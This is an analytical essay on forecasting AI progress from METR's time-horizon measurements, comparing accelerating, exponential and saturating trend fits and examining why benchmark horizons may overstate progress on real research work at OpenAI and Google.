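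METR's Thomas Kwa wrote in January 2026 that this one parameter can move the date of the first Automated Coder between 2028 and 2050. The formula alone accounts for only part of this range, since d = 0 and d = 0.1 give dates 22 months apart over thirteen doublings. But growth in computing and research staff slows in the model's later years, as the AI Futures Project explained to a reader, so a date delayed into the 2030s is delayed further. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa gives the sensitivity to the time horizon as one reason for building an alternative with 8 parameters instead of 33.

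The authors prefer an accelerating trend because they expect AI systems to eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. The horizon would then be infinite, and a straight line on a log scale never reaches infinity. Kwa calls this a good argument but adds that there is little data on how sharply the trend will bend. If the argument is right, the trend must bend at some point, but the bend could begin at a horizon of a week or of a century. One author also made the curve somewhat gentler than he otherwise would have, because companies may struggle to create very long training tasks.

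Daniel Kokotajlo reported that, with his own settings, a pure exponential put the Automated Coder in 2034, five years later than the accelerating trend did. If he also used the recent doubling time of about 4 months, the exponential gave 2030, so the faster doubling made up for most of the difference. He was also unsure whether an Automated Coder needs a one-month horizon at 80% success or a 100-year horizon. A similar gap takes nearly four years to cross on Moss's straight line and about two on the quadratic.

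By August 2026 the forecasters had found a way to rely less on the shape of the trend. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists the disagreement about acceleration among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasts based on time horizons and gives most weight to coding uplift instead, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simple version of this method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over one doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, or 4.2 doublings, which takes 21 months. With d = 0.1 it would take 18. The curvature changes the forecast by only three months because the milestone is only about four doublings away.

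This method is much more sensitive to errors in the starting level. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly a lower bound on current uplift, while surveyed Anthropic staff put theirs at 4 on average. With his other two estimates unchanged, the wait would be 44 months starting from 1.04 and 13 months starting from 4. The survey average may be too high, because people tend to overrate how much a tool helps them, but exaggerating the excess over 1 by a constant factor would not change its doubling time.

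The forecasts have moved earlier during 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the latest forecast, November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is a more advanced milestone, roughly the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. The main reason for the change was Anthropic's faster progress, not the horizon trend. METR had estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up that large at less than 4%.

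### Bends that come from the measurements

A measured trend can bend even when ability grows steadily, if difficulty rises more slowly along one part of the scale than elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Suppose, as an invented example, that steady progress normally doubles the horizon every 4 months, but that difficulty rises only a quarter as fast in this range. The horizon would then double every month from 2 to 30 minutes, and every 4 months again after that. A forecaster who saw only the data up to 30 minutes would think that progress had sped up fourfold.

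METR's published horizons show little of this effect because its method assumes that difficulty rises evenly. Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimates of each system's ability, rescaled to fit METR's axis. These estimates almost matched METR's horizons and were closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons were. METR's line may therefore be a better measure of steady growth in ability than of growth in the length of tasks that systems can do. The flat stretch ends too early to explain the fast growth of 2025, when the leading systems already had horizons of an hour or more.

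Gregory Lewis has proposed a different artefact to explain the acceleration that several measures show in 2024. The share of METR's tasks that the leading systems complete rises along a straight line until about 2024 and along a steeper one afterwards. The slope changes when systems complete about a quarter of the tasks, which is roughly where the single-step tasks end and the longer ones begin. A longer task requires many correct steps, so a small gain on each step produces a larger gain on the whole task. If the chance of getting each step right rises from 90% to 95%, the chance of completing 20 steps in a row rises from 12% to 36%. Steady progress would therefore look faster once the longer tasks determine the score.

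Lewis thinks that Epoch AI's combined index of AI capabilities may have a similar join. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and reasoning, and they separate strong systems from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. If the index does have such a join, it shares a distortion with the time horizon, and their agreement is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it seems. Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive, but the idea fits the one measure on which Epoch found no acceleration, a single benchmark that separates systems less sharply.

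Tomas Korenblit's model with uncertain task times also slightly favours a break in the trend. When Korenblit combined a straight line with a line that bends once, the bent line received 64% of the weight, although the two fitted almost equally well. The fit places the bend in early 2024, and the slope after it is nearly eight times the slope before it, a far larger change than METR's own doubling times suggest. A likely reason for the large change is that there are few early systems. On METR's revised suite, the two GPT-4 versions of 2023 have almost the same horizon, so any line through that year is nearly flat.

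The cause of the break matters for a forecast. If Lewis is right, the break happened once, when systems moved on to the longer tasks, and the best forecast for such tasks is a straight line at the recent rate. In December 2025 Kokotajlo leaned towards another explanation. Companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, the training of models by rewarding successful attempts, and could not keep expanding it at that pace, so he expected growth to fall back towards the long-run rate. A third possibility is that 2024 was the start of a lasting acceleration. From a horizon of 27 hours, the three explanations give these waiting times:

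| What happens next | One-month horizon | Thirteen doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, starting at 3.6 months | 9 months | 27 months |
| Steady doubling every 3.6 months | 9 months | 47 months |
| Return to the long-run doubling time of 196 days | 17 months | 84 months |

Growth had not fallen back by November 2026. This is evidence against an early return to the long-run rate, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two explanations, which will predict nearly the same horizons for most of the coming year.

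### The case for a slowing curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data support a levelling-off just as well as exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading systems, the newest from November 2025. Its inflection point, where growth in minutes per month starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had tried such a curve and found an inflection point far in the future.

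The difference probably comes from the scale used for fitting. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes. In minutes, an error of 5 counts the same for GPT-4, whose whole horizon is about that long, as for a system with a two-hour horizon, so the newest systems determine almost all of the curve's shape. The curve fitted much more closely in minutes than METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues accept that the comparison is unfair, because METR's line was not meant to minimise errors in minutes.

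An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. If that point was in June 2025, when the leading systems had horizons of one and a half to two hours, the ceiling would be three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the newest system in the data, passed that ceiling with a horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, and even the lowest corrected estimate of its horizon, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling.

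Their second model, which has a more plausible mechanism, multiplies the ability of the base model by a factor for reasoning, the step-by-step problem solving that OpenAI's o1 introduced in 2024. Each component follows its own S-curve. The base component reached its inflection point in November 2024, and they estimated that reasoning would reach its own on 6 June 2026. In this account, reasoning became the main source of growth just as the base models levelled off, so the combination looked exponential. Ge and colleagues also proved that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, then slows as each component levels off, and flattens after the last one.

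The simplified product in the proof can't explain why doubling times have shortened since 2024, because its curve can only bend downwards on a log scale. The model fitted to the data can, because it adds reasoning partway through. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. At METR's long-run rate, the horizon would have been between four and five hours that month. The model had reasoning halfway to its ceiling by then, so further growth in reasoning could at most double the horizon, to about nine hours. By November, METR had measured a horizon of 27 hours on its new tasks. Those tasks differ from the old ones, but a threefold gap is large, and the horizon, which is doubling every 3.6 months, shows no sign of levelling off.

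Later data have therefore refuted the dates from both models, but not the idea behind them. Ge and colleagues said that a new breakthrough could restart growth, and that they were showing how fragile the exponential forecast is rather than making a rigorous forecast of their own. Moss's saturating curve also remains possible, because 27 hours is still short of the one-month horizon that the curve almost never reaches.

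The trend could also slow because of the supply of computing power, which forecasters can observe more directly than a slight bend in a few dozen uncertain horizons. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models growth in the horizon as dependent on growth in computing power, and uses OpenAI's projection of its future computing power. It forecasts a one-month horizon at 80% success 7 years later than a straight line does. By the formula for level errors, measured horizons would have to be about 4,000 times too long to shift the date that much at the seven-month doubling time of 2025.

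## Benchmark tasks and real work: a gap that may be growing

METR measures horizons on test tasks, but most people who use the forecasts want to know about real work. If a system's horizon on real work is always the same fraction of its benchmark horizon, the benchmark trend has only a level error, but if that fraction shrinks over time, the trend has a slope error.

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the fraction is small and shrinking. He converted the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks, into METR horizons and compared them with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's data implied for the same model and 41 times as long as Google's.

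Naam also compared the companies' figures for real work with the horizon of the leading systems on 1 September 2026, which he put at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the two figures must be about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

### What the companies measured

Naam's data on OpenAI come from the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November. OpenAI had explained its method in a September report of the same name. An AI classifier judges whether coding agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is unclear.

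In the same September report, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes because the intern works under human direction. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, so counting only unaided successes cuts the success rate on those tasks by more than half. Unaided success is the right basis for comparison with METR's results because METR's test tasks allow no human help.

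Google's figure comes from the model card (a published description) for its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google's safety report on the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though it says AI is automating some parts of that research while humans remain involved.

### A constant gap and a growing one

A constant 33-fold gap equals 5.0 doublings. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, it delays every milestone by 18 months, and Google's 41-fold gap delays them by 19 months.

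If the gap also doubled every year, the horizon on real work would double only 2.33 times a year, or once every 5.1 months, compared with 3.33 times a year for the benchmark horizon. The table shows how much later AI systems would then reach a milestone on real work than on benchmarks, assuming the gap is 33-fold today.

| Doublings the benchmark horizon still needs | Delay if the gap stays 33-fold | Delay if the gap doubles every year |
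|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 months | 26 months |
| 3 | 18 months | 31 months |
| 6 | 18 months | 35 months |
| 13 | 18 months | 46 months |

The gap can't have been doubling every year for long. If it had doubled every year to reach 33-fold, there would have been no gap in late 2021, and before that AI systems would have done better on real work than on benchmarks.

### Four months of evidence, or seven

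Naam's claim that the gap is widening rests on OpenAI's data from June to October 2026, when the 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend predicts. At 3.6 months per doubling, the benchmark horizon grows by a factor of only 2.2 in four months, so an error of that size in a single estimate of the real-work horizon could create the whole difference.

OpenAI also published success rates for a slightly longer period. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. In October, agents thus succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long.

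These four percentages allow a rough estimate of the growth rate. The estimates in the table come from placing each group of tasks at its geometric mean, 2.8 or 5.7 hours, and drawing METR's logistic curve through the two points for each month.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5.0 months |
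| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon hardly grew, and its October value is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios. The 35% horizon grew almost as fast as the benchmark trend. The 50% horizon grew at a rate between these two, doubling every 5.0 months, which is about what the hypothetical yearly doubling of the gap would produce. Whether the gap is widening, and how fast, therefore depends on the success rate a forecaster chooses.

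The three rows differ because the curve became shallower. In March, each doubling of task length halved the odds of success, while in October it cut them by only 37%. Agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones. METR warns that a two-parameter curve can mislead here, because better results on long tasks can lower the fitted 80% horizon even if results on short tasks stay the same. The 80% row also extrapolates far below the two-hour lower limit of the data, so it is the least certain of the three.

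### Impossible tasks

Naam lists three objections to his own comparison. One is that some real requests are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to speed up a program that can't run any faster. The classifier could also lower the measured success rate if it wrongly marked some successes as failures.

A constant share of impossible tasks changes the slope of the trend as well as its level. Suppose that 15% of the requests in each group were impossible in both March and October. On the remaining tasks, the 80% horizon would be 17 minutes in March and 34 minutes in October. Excluding the impossible tasks would shorten the doubling time from 19 months to 7 at 80% success, and from 5.0 months to 4.1 at 50% success. Like the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, impossible tasks hide more of the progress as agents get better.

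If more than 20% of requests were impossible, no agent could reach 80% success on a random selection of them, however short the tasks. METR gives an extreme example for its own tests, saying that if 2% of the tasks in a benchmark were broken, every system would have a 99% horizon of zero. METR can inspect its tasks and remove the broken ones, as it did in January 2026, but OpenAI has to accept whatever its researchers request, including impossible tasks.

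### What researchers choose to delegate

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise in success may not be due entirely to greater ability. Such a change could have a large effect because success rates vary widely between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

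If researchers gave agents equal numbers of these two kinds of task, then shifted until three quarters were of the harder kind, the overall success rate would fall from 52% to 39% even though the agents had not changed. OpenAI reported in September that researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks. If the tasks have also become harder for their length, the data understate progress on real work and make the gap appear to widen. The data would instead overstate progress if researchers had learned which requests agents handle well and stopped making the others.

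OpenAI could separate the two effects by running its March agents on a sample of October's requests. Both sets of agents would then face the same mix of work and the same impossible tasks.

### Anthropic's lead and the index

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, so that those two companies' internal data are weak evidence about the leading systems. Such a lead can't explain the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, because those ratios compare each company's data with the benchmark horizon of its own model. It could explain why the ratios rise to 133 and 177 when Naam uses the leading systems' horizons instead. That increase is about fourfold, or two doublings, which takes seven months on benchmarks.

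Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's. METR examined the company's internal evidence, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the ratio of real-work to benchmark horizons for Anthropic's models.

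The remaining objection is that the capabilities index may not be the best basis for estimating a horizon. METR's direct measurements provide a partial check. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success. In the 2025 data, horizons at 80% success were 4 to 6 times shorter. Applied to 27 hours, that ratio would give an 80% horizon of 4.5 to 7 hours. This is 22 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so a large gap remains without the index.

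The check casts doubt on the 133-fold gap. If Naam's 26.7 hours is a horizon at 80% success, as his comparison requires, it is about as long as the one METR measured at 50%, when it should be shorter. Either the conversion from the index gives too long a horizon for the leading systems, or METR's new tasks are harder than its old ones. If the conversion exaggerates more for stronger systems, it would also make the gap appear to widen.

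Some of the 33-fold gap may come from the human times used to calculate it. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix the same issues. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, adjusting for this difference could reduce the gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold. The 80% horizon is also uncertain by about a factor of 10 on METR's own tasks. The gap is probably real, but 33-fold is a rough estimate.

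### Messy tasks in METR's own data

Kwa and colleagues found no widening of the gap within METR's task set. They scored their longer tasks on 16 features that are common in real work and might make it hard for AI systems, such as irreversible mistakes and surroundings that change while the system works. AI systems did worse on the messier tasks, which had more of these features. But among tasks that take people less than an hour, their success rate rose over time by 40 percentage points on both the messier and the cleaner ones.

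This is evidence that messiness causes a level error, but equal gains in percentage points don't guarantee equal growth in the horizon. Suppose success rose from 20% to 60% on messy tasks and from 55% to 95% on clean ones. If the odds of success halve with each doubling of task length, the messy horizon doubled 2.6 times and the clean one 4.0 times, so the ratio of the clean horizon to the messy one grew 2.6-fold. With other starting points, the same 40-point gains could mean that the ratio had shrunk.

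The tasks were also not very messy. None scored above 8 out of 16, whereas Kwa and colleagues thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. A gap that opens only for very messy work wouldn't appear in this data.

### Growth rates in other domains

METR's 2025 comparison of benchmarks, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, shows that time horizons of very different lengths can grow at similar rates. Horizons in software, mathematics and science questions were doubling every two to six months. Horizons on visual computer use, where a system operates programs by looking at the screen, were growing about as fast but were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the systems perceived images poorly. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a constant gap of that size delays a milestone by 19 to 24 months.

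Self-driving was an exception. The horizon of Tesla's driver-assistance software doubled only about 0.6 times a year, or once every 20 months. If the horizon on software tasks doubled every 3.6 months, the ratio between the two would grow more than sixfold each year. A forecaster who used software benchmarks to predict progress in driving would therefore make a slope error as well as a level error.

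Computer use is closer than driving to METR's software tasks, because both happen on a computer and developers can build practice tasks for both. Much office work shares this advantage, but METR's method may not suit some of it. METR mentions SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, on which OpenAI found that a job's price didn't predict whether a model would succeed. The price should reflect the hours an engineer needs. If those hours don't predict success either, the time horizon isn't a meaningful measure for such work.

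### Training on tasks that resemble the benchmark

Training AI systems on tasks similar to a benchmark's can raise their scores faster than their performance on real work. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from late 2025, argues that companies may be doing this unintentionally. During 2025 the leading systems had horizons between one and four hours, and METR's task set had only 14 tasks of that length. According to public descriptions, most of these tasks involve cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. AI companies have other reasons to train for both skills, and could buy or generate more practice tasks if they wanted a higher score.

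In the post's example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours but never on tasks of two to four hours, so METR's curve gave it a horizon of only 59 minutes. The longer group had only six tasks, mostly security contests. The post suggests that Anthropic avoided training the model for such contests because hacking skills are dangerous. If so, the model's horizon depended on the subject of a few tasks as well as their length.

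The post also suggests that METR's logistic curve produces the exponential trend almost automatically. A METR employee replied that other curves give an exponential trend too, and attributed it to task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a log scale while the systems' raw scores rise at a steady rate. Another commenter had estimated each horizon using only tasks close to it in length, without assuming a logistic curve, and found wider intervals but a similar trend. The post's author accepted that the choice of curve probably doesn't matter and said the overlap between the task subjects and the companies' priorities was the more serious problem. One of the METR study's authors agreed that the limited number and range of tasks was among its main weaknesses.

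Another reply shows how few tasks it takes to change a horizon. GPT-5 scored about 70% across METR's tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 about 75%, but Opus 4.5 had roughly twice the horizon. With 170 equally weighted tasks, five percentage points is eight or nine tasks. Training that helped a system solve that many more tasks, without making it better at real work, would make its horizon appear to double.

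Such training changes the slope because it affects later systems more than earlier ones. Systems from 2019 to 2023 had little or no reinforcement learning on long programming tasks, and companies have expanded it greatly since late 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculates that the horizon grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. Its author, like Kokotajlo, expects growth to slow again. If training on benchmark-like tasks inflated the horizon by a further factor of two each year, true growth would be fivefold a year instead of tenfold, and the true doubling time would be 5.1 months, the same as in the hypothetical case where the gap doubles every year.

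If the inflation stopped growing, it would raise the level of a trend fitted only to later systems without changing its slope. Including earlier systems would still make the trend too steep.

How METR chooses tasks may add to the problem. It mostly builds tasks that AI systems can't do yet but might manage within one or two years, which could favour the kinds of work where progress is fastest. METR also points out that companies can use any automatically graded task for reinforcement learning. To avoid overestimating performance on real work, METR would need to build tasks that are more realistic than the ones companies use for training, which it considers hard.

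OpenAI's internal data suggest that much of the progress on benchmarks carries over to real work. Success doubled in seven months on two-to-four-hour requests that researchers had chosen because they needed the work done. But the requests were mostly for programming and research support, which are close to what companies train models for, and the count left out tasks with unclear outcomes.

METR's newest tests include work that is harder to grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues still found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks. A usefulness rating doesn't convert directly into a task length, so these results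 can't yet show whether judgement is improving more slowly than programming.
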